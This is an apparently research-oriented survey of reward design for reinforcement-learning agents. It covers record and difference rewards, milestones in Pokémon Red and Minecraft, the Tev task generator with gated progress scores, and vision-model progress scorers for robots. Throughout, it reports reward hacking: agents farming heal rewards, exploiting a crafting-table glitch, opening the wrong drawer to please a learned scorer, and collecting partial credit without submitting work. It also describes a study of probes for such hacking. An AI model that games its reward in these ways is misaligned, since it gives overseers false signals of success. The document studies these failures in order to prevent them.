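A robot hand that brings an object almost to its target and then drops it keeps everything it has earned for the approach. Petrenko et al. and Kedia et al. both discourage this by ending the episode when the object falls, so the agent loses the chance to earn more from later targets. This offers little protection near the end of an episode, when there is little left to earn.

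Wang and colleagues' rule instead resumes the penalties if the robot climbs onto the platform and then slides off. The robot can lose up to 8 points at every step until it gets back on or the episode ends.

A single false reading is harder to undo with a record reward than with a difference reward. Suppose the robot is at three metres and its sensor briefly reads nine. A difference reward gives it 6 points and takes them back when the reading returns to normal. A record reward gives it the 6 points permanently, then gives it nothing for driving from three metres to nine. With a penalty of 1 point for each step without a record, driving that distance would score no better than standing still.

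Ordinary measurement noise also produces reward. Suppose the robot stands still for 100 steps while its position readings vary independently around the true value, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. On average, the highest reading will be about 25 centimetres too high, so the robot earns that much reward without moving. A difference reward would total zero on average. Simulations can avoid this problem by calculating the reward from exact positions.

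Another weakness of a rule that counts records is that it rewards a tiny improvement as much as a large one. The table shows three rules applied to a version of the robot that can take shorter steps. Each run lasts twenty steps, and the counting rule deducts 1 point per step except while the robot is at the far end.

| Run | Record, by size | Record, by count | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
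| One metre per step, then wait at the end | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Half a metre per step | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Five metres, ten-step pause, five metres | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| One centimetre per step | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Touch the end and return | 10 | −10 | 0 |

The best possible score under the counting rule is zero. The robot that creeps 20 centimetres gets that score, as do the two that reach the end without pausing, while the one that pauses on the way scores worse. These scores are derived from Wang and colleagues' formula, not measured in an experiment. Their full design also gives the robot a bonus for finishing in the right posture, but only if it has reached the goal. The high success rate shows that their trained robot did not merely creep, but the record rule alone gives no extra reward for reaching the goal.

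Wang and colleagues value slow movement. Their rule lets a climbing robot keep one leg on the ground until the other is secure, and the penalty for hard contact doesn't compete with a reward for speed. The rule doesn't penalize slow progress, but it does penalize a complete pause. On the real robot, the torso stopped near the platform's edge about a second into the climb, while the robot lifted and placed its leading leg. The robot would have incurred the penalty for forward position then, though its lower body may still have been setting records for height.

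### The best point or the end point

The choice between a record reward and a difference reward depends largely on whether the best state can be kept. A chemist can save a promising molecule, and a Sonic level ends as soon as the player passes the finish, so in both cases reaching the best state once is enough. But a robot can lose an object a moment after grasping it. If the object has to be in place at the end, the reward should depend on where it ends up.

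Sometimes a peak matters because its effects can't be undone. Nägele and colleagues trained a simulated spacecraft to land without going too fast at any point, for example to avoid overheating. A measure based on its final speed would miss damage from overheating earlier in the descent. Penalizing its highest speed gave a better balance between speed and landing performance than penalizing its squared speed at every step.

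*Travel Back to Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of score in one system. When an attempt is going badly, the language-model agent can write a short note about what it has learned, return its environment to an earlier state, and try again from there. The training program rewards the agent's actions partly according to the progress at the end of each attempt, and rewards the note according to how much more progress the new attempt makes than the abandoned one.

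In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, progress is the fraction of goal conditions that the agent has met. Ye and colleagues train the agent's actions using its progress at the end of each attempt, but judge the notes by comparing the highest progress on each attempt. If the agent meets two of three conditions and then undoes one, the attempt scores one third for training its actions and two thirds for judging the notes. The researchers use the same two scores in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, and point out that they differ when an agent can undo progress.

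For Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, the end point serves both purposes. Progress is the reduction in the number of moves needed to solve the puzzle. Pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve, and the program then counts the attempt as no progress. A record reward would still give credit for the moves that brought the box closer before it got stuck.

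## Milestones and partial credit in long tasks

In Sokoban, a program can calculate how many moves remain. Most long tasks have no such number, so designers list events that should happen along the way and reward the agent for each one.

### Milestones in two video games

The 1996 Game Boy game Pokémon Red is a long task of this kind. The player explores towns and caves, trains a team of creatures and fights a series of gym leaders. In 2023 the programmer Peter Whidden published *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning*, a video about his attempts to train an agent on the game. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, the agent defeated the first gym leader but couldn't find its way through the next cave, Mt. Moon. It also kept buying Magikarp, a creature of little use in battle. A reward for the team's total levels may explain the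 purchases, since even a useless creature would raise the total.

Whidden later joined Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), who in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* trained agents on roughly the first fifth of the game. They combined four rewards:

- 2 points for each completed event, such as an important battle or a step in the story
- 0.005 points for each map position the agent hadn't yet visited in the episode
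- half a point for each level of the team, up to 22 levels in total, and an eighth of a point for each level after that
- 2.5 points times the fraction of a creature's health that the agent restores

The first two are one-time rewards, so an agent can't collect them repeatedly by walking back and forth. The third has a soft cap, which makes endless fights with wild creatures less worthwhile. A level total also drops when the player puts a creature into storage. A difference reward would deduct points for this harmless action, while a record reward would not.

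The healing reward had no such protection. It credited restored health without deducting for damage, much as the shuttling robot's rule gave points only for forward steps. An agent earned 1.25 points when a creature lost half its health and recovered, so doing this twice earned more than an event. Agents that started with the creature Bulbasaur learned to fight wild Zubats in Mt. Moon. Both sides could restore their own health, so the battles went on almost indefinitely. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent went to a Pokémon Center, where healing earned it another reward.

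| Starting creature and rewards | Beat first gym leader | Reached next city | Heals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulbasaur, all rewards | 95% | 0% | 399 |
| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 97% | 26% | 9 |
| Squirtle, all rewards | 99% | 85% | 13 |
| Squirtle, no healing reward | 99% | 91% | 1 |
| Squirtle, no level reward | 95% | 79% | 12 |
| Squirtle, exploration reward × 10 | 4% | 0% | 0 |
| Squirtle, no exploration reward | 0% | 0% | 0 |

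Without the healing reward, however, agents hardly ever visited a Pokémon Center, which is where the player restarts after the whole team faints. After a defeat they had to walk all the way from their home town. The Squirtle agents still reached the next city, but they beat its gym leader in only 7 percent of episodes, compared with 27 percent with the reward. A one-time reward for each Center might have encouraged visits without causing the endless battles, but Pleines and colleagues didn't test one.

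Even if each milestone is rewarded only once, designers must still choose the size of the reward. At the normal rate, 400 new map positions earn as much as one event. At ten times that rate, only 40 are needed, and the agents explored while avoiding battles and menus to save time. Events have a similar problem because they all earn 2 points, so an optional potion earns as much as a gym badge. Agents often skipped the second badge.

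The timing of rewards also affected the agents' choices. When agents could choose their starting creature, they consistently picked Charmander, although Squirtle is better against the first gym leader. Charmander takes one fewer button press to reach, so its reward arrives slightly sooner. With the discount factor of 0.997, a point that arrives 3,000 steps later is worth about 0.0001 points now, and beating the gym leader takes longer than that. The agent therefore had almost no incentive to consider which creature would win the fight.

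The level reward was largely unnecessary. Without it, agents reached about the same levels, because most events are battles that raise levels anyway. They also completed 4.6 of seven milestones on average, compared with 4.2 under the full set of rewards, but this difference could be chance, since each setup had five training runs and results varied widely. *PokeRL* (2026), a later paper on the game, reports that agents still went in circles to exploit shaping rewards.

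Minecraft shows a different failure, in which even the first reward was for false progress. OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) trained an agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new game. This takes a long sequence of items, each needed for later ones. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts, the agent found a glitch that let it get a crafting table in its inventory without crafting one. The agent couldn't use this table to make anything, but the reward function counted it as the real item.

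The researchers suspected that this was the main reason an agent trained directly from the general model failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. Another version, which first received extra training on human play from the early game, made an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of episodes and a diamond one in 2.5 percent.

Giving the reward only once couldn't have prevented the exploit, because the agent needed only one false table to earn it. The reward function needed to check that the agent had crafted the table or could use it. The agent couldn't use the false table to make later items, so the exploit cut it off from further rewards. But an agent can learn from that loss only if it sometimes makes a real table and uses it.

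### A task built backward from its answer

Half-finished work is easier to check if the designer knows exactly what it should look like. In Tev, Hu and colleagues therefore create the answer before the task. Their program first generates a complete and correct hidden world, such as all the customers, products and transactions of a retail company. It then lays out the work as a graph showing which stages depend on others. Next it writes the hidden world into ordinary files and damages them according to a plan, for example by deleting or duplicating records. The agent receives the damaged files and instructions for repairing them, while the graders keep the original.

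One demonstration task asks the agent to reconstruct a fictitious company's accounts. The annual report lists $239 million in cash, an amendment lists $243 million, and a data file lists $246 million. A written policy specifies which source takes priority. The graders use $246 million as the correct answer because the program that generated the task started from that number and planted the other two. The agent can also find evidence of the error in the original report, where the asset figures add up to 1,165 but the total is given as 1,187.

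Hu and colleagues generated 1,170 training tasks this way, in seven areas of computing and mathematics. A typical task has six stages and eight progress checks. Coding agents wrote the programs that generate the tasks, and the researchers reviewed the specifications. After that, no language model takes part in generating or grading a task.

### Credit that depends on earlier steps

Each check v in a task has a weight w_v, and the weights add up to 1. A scorer compares the agent's files with the hidden world and gives the check a score c_v(s) between 0 and 1. The progress measure is

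Φ(s) = Σ w_v c̃_v(s),

where c̃_v(s) is the lowest score among check v and everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. No step can therefore earn a higher score than the weakest step beneath it.

Suppose an agent must load some sales records, repair them and write a report of the totals. The three steps have weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and each step depends on the one before. Suppose also that the check on the report accepts made-up totals.

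| State of the work | Scores for the three steps | Φ without gating | Φ with gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records loaded | 1, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Records loaded, report faked | 1, 0, 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Half repaired, report faked | 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| All three steps done | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loaded records then destroyed | 0, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

Without gating, the faked report earns 0.4 for no real work, but with gating it earns nothing because the repair it depends on scores zero. The last row shows that gating also removes credit for everything built on the records if the agent destroys them.

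But gating doesn't detect the false report. An agent that has done half the repair gets half the credit for the false report, and one that has finished the repair gets all of it. Gating stops an agent from skipping ahead to an easy check, but each check still has to be sound. For instance, gating wouldn't have helped with the false crafting table if the agent had already gathered the materials for a real one.

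The progress measure Φ can also withhold credit from good work. If an agent makes an early mistake but does everything afterwards correctly, the later steps earn little until the agent fixes the mistake. Φ then jumps, because the fix adds the credit for all those steps at once.

Hu and colleagues therefore test the checks before admitting a task. They try 14 ways of gaming it, including submitting empty files, copying the input, producing the right format with minimal content and looking for the private answers. Each attempt must score exactly zero, both on Φ and on the strict test that decides whether the agent has passed. They also damage the cause of each part of the reward, and that part must then fall. Φ must also rise to 1 along a known solution and drop when the program undoes completed work.

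The program that calculates Φ shares no code with the one that decides whether the agent has passed, so a bug in one doesn't automatically affect the other. Two further programs solve the task independently, and if their outputs differ, the task is rejected as ambiguous. These precautions are unusually thorough, but all four programs follow the same specification, so separate code can't rule out a mistake in it. During training, the agent may also find an exploit that isn't among the 14.

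### When every attempt fails

Hu and colleagues built this elaborate measure because rewarding only complete success works badly when an algorithm compares attempts within a group. For attempt i, GRPO calculates

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A positive A_i makes the actions in that attempt more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. When every attempt fails, every A_i is zero.

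Larger groups make this less common, but not by enough. Hu and colleagues use 24 attempts per task. At a 5 percent success rate, 29 percent of groups that size would still give the model nothing to learn from, compared with 66 percent of groups of eight. At 1 percent, the figures are 79 and 92 percent. Their untrained 27-billion-parameter model solved only about 3 percent of the tasks.

In a group of eight attempts with one success, the successful attempt gets an advantage (A) of about 2.6 and each failure gets −0.38, no matter how close it came to finishing.

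Tev gives each attempt a reward of

R = 1[pass] + 0.25 Φ(s_T),

where the first term is 1 if the agent submits work that passes the strict test and 0 otherwise, and s_T is the final state of its files. The second term is the sum of a difference reward, which telescopes because Φ starts at zero. During training, each turn receives credit for its own change in Φ and for the rewards that follow.

Hu and colleagues ran 24 groups of eight attempts on versions of the retail task, half with the untrained model and half with a trained one. All 192 attempts failed, so a reward for success alone would have given the model nothing to learn from. But the final value of Φ varied within every group. Common stopping points were 0.05, 0.26, 0.69, 0.78 and 0.90, and some attempts reached 1, meaning the agent had a complete solution but never submitted it.

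If four failed attempts in a group end with Φ at 0.05, 0.26, 0.69 and 0.90, GRPO's formula gives them values of about −1.3, −0.6, 0.6 and 1.3. Multiplying every Φ by 0.25 doesn't change these results, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. In a group without a success, Φ is the entire objective, however small its weight. A flaw in Φ would do the most damage on the hardest tasks, where successes are too rare to correct it.

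### What training on Tev achieved

After training, the 27-billion-parameter model solved 5 of 18 tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam within five attempts, up from 3, and its success rate per attempt rose from 12 to 16 percent. The much stronger GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also solved 5 tasks, but they succeeded on 28 percent of attempts. On an 18-task subset of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder benchmark, the trained model's success rate per attempt rose from 4 to 10 percent. These figures count only complete solutions, so a model that had only learned to raise Φ would not have improved on them.

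Hu and colleagues tested parts of the design on a smaller model with 9 billion parameters. The table shows the model's results on the same 18 tasks. The average score includes partial credit from the benchmark's own graders.

| Reward during training | Average score | Tasks solved within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.25 | 1 |
| Success only | 0.25 | 1 |
| Success plus the level of Φ at every turn | 0.29 | 1 |
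| Success plus the change in Φ | 0.29 | 2 |

Progress rewards clearly raised the average score, but their advantage in complete solutions comes from one task. Rewarding success alone also used more compute, at 16.7 GPU-hours per training step compared with 9.0 for the full method, because the program discards groups in which every attempt earns the same reward and has to run others.

As the example of the robot on the track suggests, agents rewarded for the level of Φ earned reward repeatedly for staying in a good state, and more of them ran out of room before submitting their work. That version also credited each turn only with its own reward, not with later rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding the level.

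Two other versions used a language model to construct tasks. In one, the model wrote the strict test from the files the agent could see, and in the other, it created the whole task from the prompt. With a reward for success alone, these versions had average scores of 0.24 and 0.23, close to the 0.25 for the same reward on the original tasks. The hidden world therefore seems to have helped mainly by making Φ possible. None of the experiments removed the gating or the probes, so their contribution is unknown.

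### Rare success against reliable partial progress

Tev deliberately gives up the guarantee of potential-based shaping by keeping the credit for the final Φ. Any single pass still scores higher than any single failure, since a pass earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25.

This doesn't hold for averages. Suppose one policy passes 10 percent of the time and otherwise ends with Φ = 0. Its average reward is 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125. Another policy never passes but always ends at Φ = 0.8, so its average reward is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Training on this reward favours the second policy, even though it never completes the task.

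The appendix to Hu and colleagues' paper acknowledges this and works out how far it can go. The worst case is a policy that never passes but always ends at Φ = 1, for an average of 0.25. A policy whose failures all end at zero needs a success rate of 0.25/1.25, or 20 percent, to match it. In general, the reward can prefer the less successful policy only if the gap between their success rates is below

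0.2 × (1 − p₁),

where p₁ is the lower success rate. The gap in the example is 10 percentage points, so it falls within the range.

A model that starts with a success rate of 3 percent may spend much of its training within the 20-point limit. The conflict could arise if an agent has to choose between a risky method that sometimes solves the whole task and a safe one that reliably completes most of it. It could also arise over submission, because an agent that keeps working on its files until it runs out of room can earn up to 0.25 without submitting them. The untrained model ran out of room in 52 percent of its attempts.

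Hu and colleagues point out that any such distortion would show up in the pass rates they report. The smaller model's success rate per attempt was 7 percent with progress rewards and 6 percent without. This shows no sign of harm, though 18 tasks are too few to be strong evidence. A smaller weight on Φ would also reduce the risk. At a weight of 0.05, the limit would fall below 5 points, and the two policies in the example would earn 0.105 and 0.04, so the more successful one would earn more. Hu and colleagues used 0.25 throughout and didn't tune it.

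### Milestones for agents that operate screens

A designer can't generate a hidden world for every app or website. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) takes its milestones from the agent's own successes instead. When the agent completes a task on a simulated phone, a language model summarises the attempt as a list of key steps, such as "Search button clicked". If the agent later finds a better route, the model revises the list.

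A pointer marks the next milestone on the list. At each step, a program compares a description of the agent's action with that milestone and moves the pointer forward if the two are similar enough. The agent can't earn credit for the fourth milestone before the third, which is a simple form of gating. But because the program doesn't check what happened on the phone, an action that sounds right could earn the milestone even if it had no effect. The pointer also doesn't move back if the agent later undoes its work.

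In a successful attempt, only the steps that reach a milestone earn extra credit. In a failed attempt, every step earns k/K, where k is the number of milestones reached and K is the number on the list, and steps that reach a milestone also earn a bonus. Each step of a failed attempt that reached three of four milestones therefore earns 0.75, before any bonus. The program then multiplies the milestone reward by a weight that shrinks during training.

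On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, training with milestone rewards raised the success rate of a model with 7 billion parameters from 32.8 to 44.0 percent. The model reached 39.7 percent with a reward for success alone and 36.2 percent with a trained model scoring each step. On the hardest tasks, the milestone method scored 19.0 percent, the original model 14.3 and the success-only version 9.5. These percentages match 4, 3 and 2 successes out of 21, so they are weak evidence about difficult tasks.

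Zheng and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the reward. Performance fell most when failed attempts no longer earned k/K at every step, which suggests that this partial credit was the most useful part. Giving the same credit to successful attempts made the results worse. Keeping the weight constant instead of shrinking it did not hurt performance. Revising the milestones mattered less than the method's name implies. Fixed lists written by people averaged 52.2 percent across two benchmarks, compared with 52.6 percent for lists that changed during training.

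Because the milestones come from successful attempts, the method provides none for a task until the agent has solved it once. Tev can reward progress on tasks that no attempt has completed.

The fixed order is another limitation, since a task may have several good routes. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) measured how closely completing a list of subgoals matched success on website tasks. A language model wrote the lists, and a separate check determined which subgoals each attempt had completed. Only 60 percent of successful attempts completed every subgoal. In the others, the agent had often found a valid route that skipped a subgoal, and a pointer would have stopped at the first subgoal the agent missed.

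The fraction of subgoals completed predicted success better. When one successful and one failed attempt are picked at random, the successful one has the higher fraction about 84 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Wang, Gooding and colleagues trained a model to estimate this kind of progress and rewarded an agent for changes in the model's estimate. The agent solved 43.0 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 35.1 percent for the same base model trained with an earlier method.

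About a fifth of the attempts that completed every subgoal still failed the task. A reward based only on the subgoals would have given these attempts full credit. The agent had already trained on such subgoals, which may have caused some of the mismatch, but there is no comparison with its earlier attempts to test this.

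## Robot progress scored by vision models

The progress measures for games, office tasks and phone apps used game memory, files or text. A real robot has no such record. In a simulator, a program can look up the position of every object, but in a kitchen only the camera images show whether the cup is in the box. Engineers can track one object and reward the robot for reducing a distance, but they have to repeat that work for every task.

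The alternative is a model that estimates progress from the images and a written instruction. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys such models and explains that estimating progress is harder than recognising success because the same image can mean different amounts of progress, depending on the instruction and on what the robot did earlier. Most recent progress models build on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text.

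### Questions for a frozen model

The approach that takes the least work is to use an existing vision-language model without further training. Generative Value Learning (GVL) shuffles the frames of a video and prompts the model to give each one a completion percentage. Shuffling stops the model from assigning higher percentages to frames just because they come later.

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that many models understand a video better than they can express it in percentages. Their prompt presents the video so far as one in which a robot completes the task, and the model has to decide whether this is true. Instead of letting the model write an answer, the program reads off the probability that the next word would be "True". The score after t frames is

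r_t = log p("True" | first t frames, instruction).

If the probability rises from 1 to 20 percent, the score rises from −4.6 to −1.6.

Chen and colleagues compared TOPReward and GVL on 497 recordings of successful attempts, using value-order correlation, which is 1 if the score rises with every frame. When both used the same 8-billion-parameter model, TOPReward reached 0.94 and GVL 0.32. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on another set of recordings, GVL did better, at 0.57 compared with 0.43.

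The score can correlate highly with progress without being a percentage of the work done. The probability of "True" could stay near zero until the last step of a long task. To draw progress curves, Chen and colleagues rescale each recording's scores to run from 0 to 1, but this would also make a useless attempt whose score rose from −6.0 to −5.9 look 100 percent complete. They therefore use the raw scores to compare attempts. The raw scores depend on the instruction, averaging −1.68 with the right one and −5.04 with one from another task, though telling apart two objects in the same scene is a harder test.

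### Elapsed time as a label

Training a scorer requires progress labels, and the easiest way to get them is from elapsed time. In a successful demonstration with T frames, frame t gets the label t/T.

If progress is labeled as the fraction of a video's running time that has passed, the same action can get different labels. When one person takes four seconds to grasp a cup and two more to put it in a box, the grasp is labeled 4/6, or 0.67. When another person grasps the cup just as quickly but hesitates for four seconds before making the same two-second move, the grasp is labeled 0.4, and the label rises to 0.8 during the pause. A model that sees several frames at once could learn from this to score waiting as progress.

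Similar images cause a different error. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a robot has to move several objects, picking up the first can look almost the same as picking up the second. If these two moments are equally common and are labelled 0.2 and 0.7, a model that sees only the current image and minimises its squared error will score both at 0.45.

The elapsed-time label also never falls, because successful demonstrations contain little or no work that is later reversed. People rate progress differently. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) had 18 people rate five recordings of a robot making tea on a scale from 0 to 100. The final rating averaged 92 for a flawless run and 94 for a run where the robot missed the stirrer but went back for it. It averaged 61 when the robot stirred without the stirrer, and 23 when it dropped the cup at the start. Elapsed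 time would give all of these recordings 100 at the end.

### The change between two images

Some scorers compare an earlier image with a later one and estimate the change in progress directly. VLAC, the model in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), takes a pair of images and a written goal. It predicts how much progress the robot gained or lost between the two images and whether the task is done. Its training data include setbacks, periods without progress and videos paired with the wrong instruction.

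This resembles a difference reward, which telescopes because every step uses the same Φ. But if a model judges each pair of images separately, its scores may not be consistent with any single Φ. If it gives 0.2 for a step forward and deducts only 0.1 for the step back, a robot can keep earning 0.1 by repeating the two steps.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Robo-Dopamine limits this error by scaling each change. The model receives the start, the goal and the two images to compare. A positive change counts as a share of the remaining work, and a negative one as a share of the progress so far. From 0.5, a change of +0.4 leads to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. Going back to 0.5 should count as −0.29, but if the model outputs −0.2, the estimate falls only to 0.56. Repeating the same two changes pushes it towards 0.62 but no higher, so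 the scaling caps the manufactured progress without eliminating it.

### Setbacks on recorded video

Liang and colleagues tested 27 scorers on 1,117 videos of real robots carrying out 52 tasks under learned policies. The videos include natural failures, retries and lost progress. People marked when each part of a task was completed or undone, and a program turned these marks into a true progress curve.

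The table includes two more trained models. Robometer predicts progress and success, and it also compares attempts. *RoboReward* (Lee, 2026) introduced the model of the same name, which grades attempts from 1 to 5. The first column gives value-order correlation on successful attempts. The others give the share of real setbacks that each scorer detected and the share of its reported setbacks that were real.

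| Scorer | Order correlation | Setbacks detected | Reports that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time alone | 1.00 | 0% | – |
| RoboReward, 4B | 0.81 | 4.4% | 20.9% |
| Robometer, 4B | 0.83 | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.79 | 42.2% | 16.7% |
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.38 | 50.3% | 11.1% |
| VLAC, 2B | 0.37 | 31.2% | 11.8% |
| Robo-Dopamine, 3B | 0.32 | 40.1% | 13.5% |

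A score based only on elapsed time would get a perfect correlation without using the video, so the correlation is almost useless as evidence that a scorer tracks the task. Detection rates can also mislead. About one in ten of the changes in these videos was a setback, so setbacks reported at random would be real about 10 percent of the time. TOPReward detected half the setbacks, but only 11 percent of the setbacks it reported were real.

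In one video, a robot knocks over a shelf while putting books back, and true progress drops to zero. Five of the nine scorers that Liang and colleagues plotted lowered their estimates when the shelf fell, and two ended with higher estimates than before. The camera can also miss the decisive moment. No scorer in the test had a way to flag an insufficient view, and most models that compared pairs of images still gave scores indicating progress when the view showed nothing of the task.

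The models were better at judging finished attempts. RoboReward missed nearly every setback, but the tenth of attempts it scored highest contained about twice as many fully complete ones as a random selection. Robometer sorted attempts equally well. It also gave final scores typical of success to few of the deceptive failures, such as wiping without removing the stain or putting an object in the wrong place. VLAC's larger version and TOPReward each gave such scores to at least half of these failures.

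### When a policy trains on the score

Testing a scorer on recordings shows only how it judges the failures in those recordings. A policy in training produces new failures, and training reinforces any that score well. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Robometer under these conditions in *CriticHack*.

Luo and colleagues used a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They trained copies of one initial policy on different rewards and measured the results from the simulator's state, which wasn't available to Robometer. The first learned reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the end of an attempt. The second followed the method that Robometer's developers recommend, which combines the model's progress estimate with a small penalty per step and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success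 exceeds 0.6.

| Reward during training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed, but opened the upper drawer further |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer's success estimate | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Robometer's progress estimate, with its success check | 22.9% | 25.2% |
| How far the middle drawer was really open | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Success rose in every case, but both Robometer rewards also taught the robot to open the wrong drawer. A developer who watched only the success rate would have missed this. The success check didn't help, because in a related set of attempts it accepted 89 percent of wrong-drawer failures and only 73 percent of successes. On a real robot arm, policies trained on Robometer's success estimate opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 percent of 120 trials, up from 8.3 percent before training.

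In a more restricted experiment, training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steered the robot's movements. In one run, the average Robometer score rose from 0.39 to 0.81, while successes fell from 11 to 2 out of 32 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 4 to 28.

The same happened in a cube-stacking task with LIV, a model that scores how similar the final image is to the instruction. In all four runs, LIV's score rose and the number of successes fell, in one case from 24 to 3 out of 64. In that run, a policy trained on true completion reached 57 successes, but its LIV score was lower than before training.

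Training robots against learned scores can teach them useful behaviour. VLAC raised success on four real tasks from about 30 to about 90 percent within 200 attempts. Lee trained a real robot with RoboReward and got better results than with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but worse than with rewards from people. However, Luo and colleagues' experiment shows why success rates alone can't rule out that a policy has also learned an exploit.

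### How an accurate scorer rewards the wrong drawer

On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time. That figure obscures its poor performance on the important failures, those involving the wrong drawer. Robometer ranked successes above these only 54 percent of the time, hardly better than chance, and above the other failures 91 percent of the time. Because only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer, the easier cases dominate the weighted average (0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91).

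Luo and colleagues explain what happens next with a standard result about training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. The best policy multiplies each attempt's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's score and β is the weight of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. This implies an average of about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt earned its group's average and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17 to 30 percent of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 percent, replacing some of the remaining failures. Wrong-drawer failures can therefore become more common even if they score lower than successes, as long as they score higher than the attempts they replace.

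This suggests a test that a developer can run before training. Luo and colleagues scored the initial policy's attempts in three versions of the stacking task, which differed in the cubes' positions and the decoy's colour. They predicted that training on Robometer would increase stacking of the wrong cube in only one version. There, wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent of attempts, and in the other two versions they fell from 18 percent to zero. Someone has to label a few hundred attempts for the test, and it covers only the kinds of failure the developer has thought of.

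### Showing the scorer more failures

If successful demonstrations never show work being undone, the obvious remedy is to add examples that do. One common method is to play part of a video backward and have the progress labels decrease during that part. Lee instead cuts successful videos short to create partial attempts and pairs others with different instructions to create failures.

Reversed videos are easy to make, but they can mislead a model about what setbacks look like. Liang and colleagues note that real setbacks unfold forward in time. A reversed video of a robot putting down a cup shows the gripper lifting it again, not the cup slipping and rolling away. RoboReward detects setbacks poorly, but that doesn't show whether shortened videos are the cause, because its five-grade scale is too coarse to register most changes.

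Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, give stronger evidence for training on varied failures. Their model writes a short explanation of what changed in the video before it estimates progress. To train it, they inserted random actions into successful simulator demonstrations. Some attempts ended after these actions, while others returned to the demonstrator's path. The simulator supplied the true distances between gripper, object and goal for the progress labels. They also reversed short sections of real videos.

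In tests on 40 tasks, robots started from random behaviour and had only a vision model's progress scores as a reward. Robots trained with SOLE-R1 succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. Training with the general-purpose models failed mainly because robots found ways to get high progress scores without doing the task. SOLE-R1's failures more often came from scores that were too flat or noisy to learn from.

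Training SOLE-R1 only on expert attempts substantially increased this kind of reward hacking, even though the training data still included simple reversed clips. The resulting model gave overly high scores to scenes that merely looked close to the goal. Removing the written explanations mostly made the scores flatter and noisier. Schroeder and colleagues compared the highest progress score in each attempt with the highest true reward, which would miss a robot that finished the task and then undid it.

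On Liang and colleagues' videos, SOLE-R1 detected 49 percent of the setbacks, but only 15 percent of the setbacks it reported were real. Robometer was more accurate about which attempts had succeeded, yet in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, robots trained with it learned almost nothing outside one group of simulated tasks. Neither good nor bad results on recorded video reliably predict results in training.

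Training scorers on real failures should help more than training them on artificial ones. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) found that three leading scorers gave too much credit to unsafe, clumsy or superficial behaviour, and that adding even a modest amount of real bad behaviour to the training data reduced these errors. But VLAC-Cut, a model trained on failures, setbacks and recoveries, still gave half the deceptive failures in Liang and colleagues' test a score typical of success. It had the best balance of detection and false alarms among the specialised single-camera scorers, so its training may have helped with some kinds of failure and not others.

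### Doubt about unfamiliar states

No collection of failures can cover everything a robot will try, so ProgAgent keeps training its scorer while the robot learns. The scorer takes three frames i, j and g, in that order, from an expert video and estimates (j − i)/(g − i). If i is the first frame and g the last, this is the fraction of the video that has elapsed by frame j.

The scorer predicts a normal distribution instead of a single number. On expert videos, training pulls that distribution towards the label. On the robot's own attempts, a second part of training, called push-back, pulls it towards a mean of zero and a high variance. A state that appears only in the robot's attempts should therefore receive little reward. Push-back also applies to the robot's successful attempts, so training on the expert videos has to keep the scores for good work high.

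After training on three simulated tasks in sequence, ProgAgent pressed a button in 98.8 percent of attempts, opened a door in 73.5 percent and closed a window in 72.6 percent. Rank2Reward, which learns a reward from the order of video frames, reached 43.1, 54.8 and 61.7 percent on the same tasks. ProgAgent also has methods to keep it from forgetting earlier tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. When Tan and colleagues removed push-back, success on the window task fell substantially. They attribute the drop to false credit in unfamiliar states, but they didn't measure scoring errors directly in this experiment.

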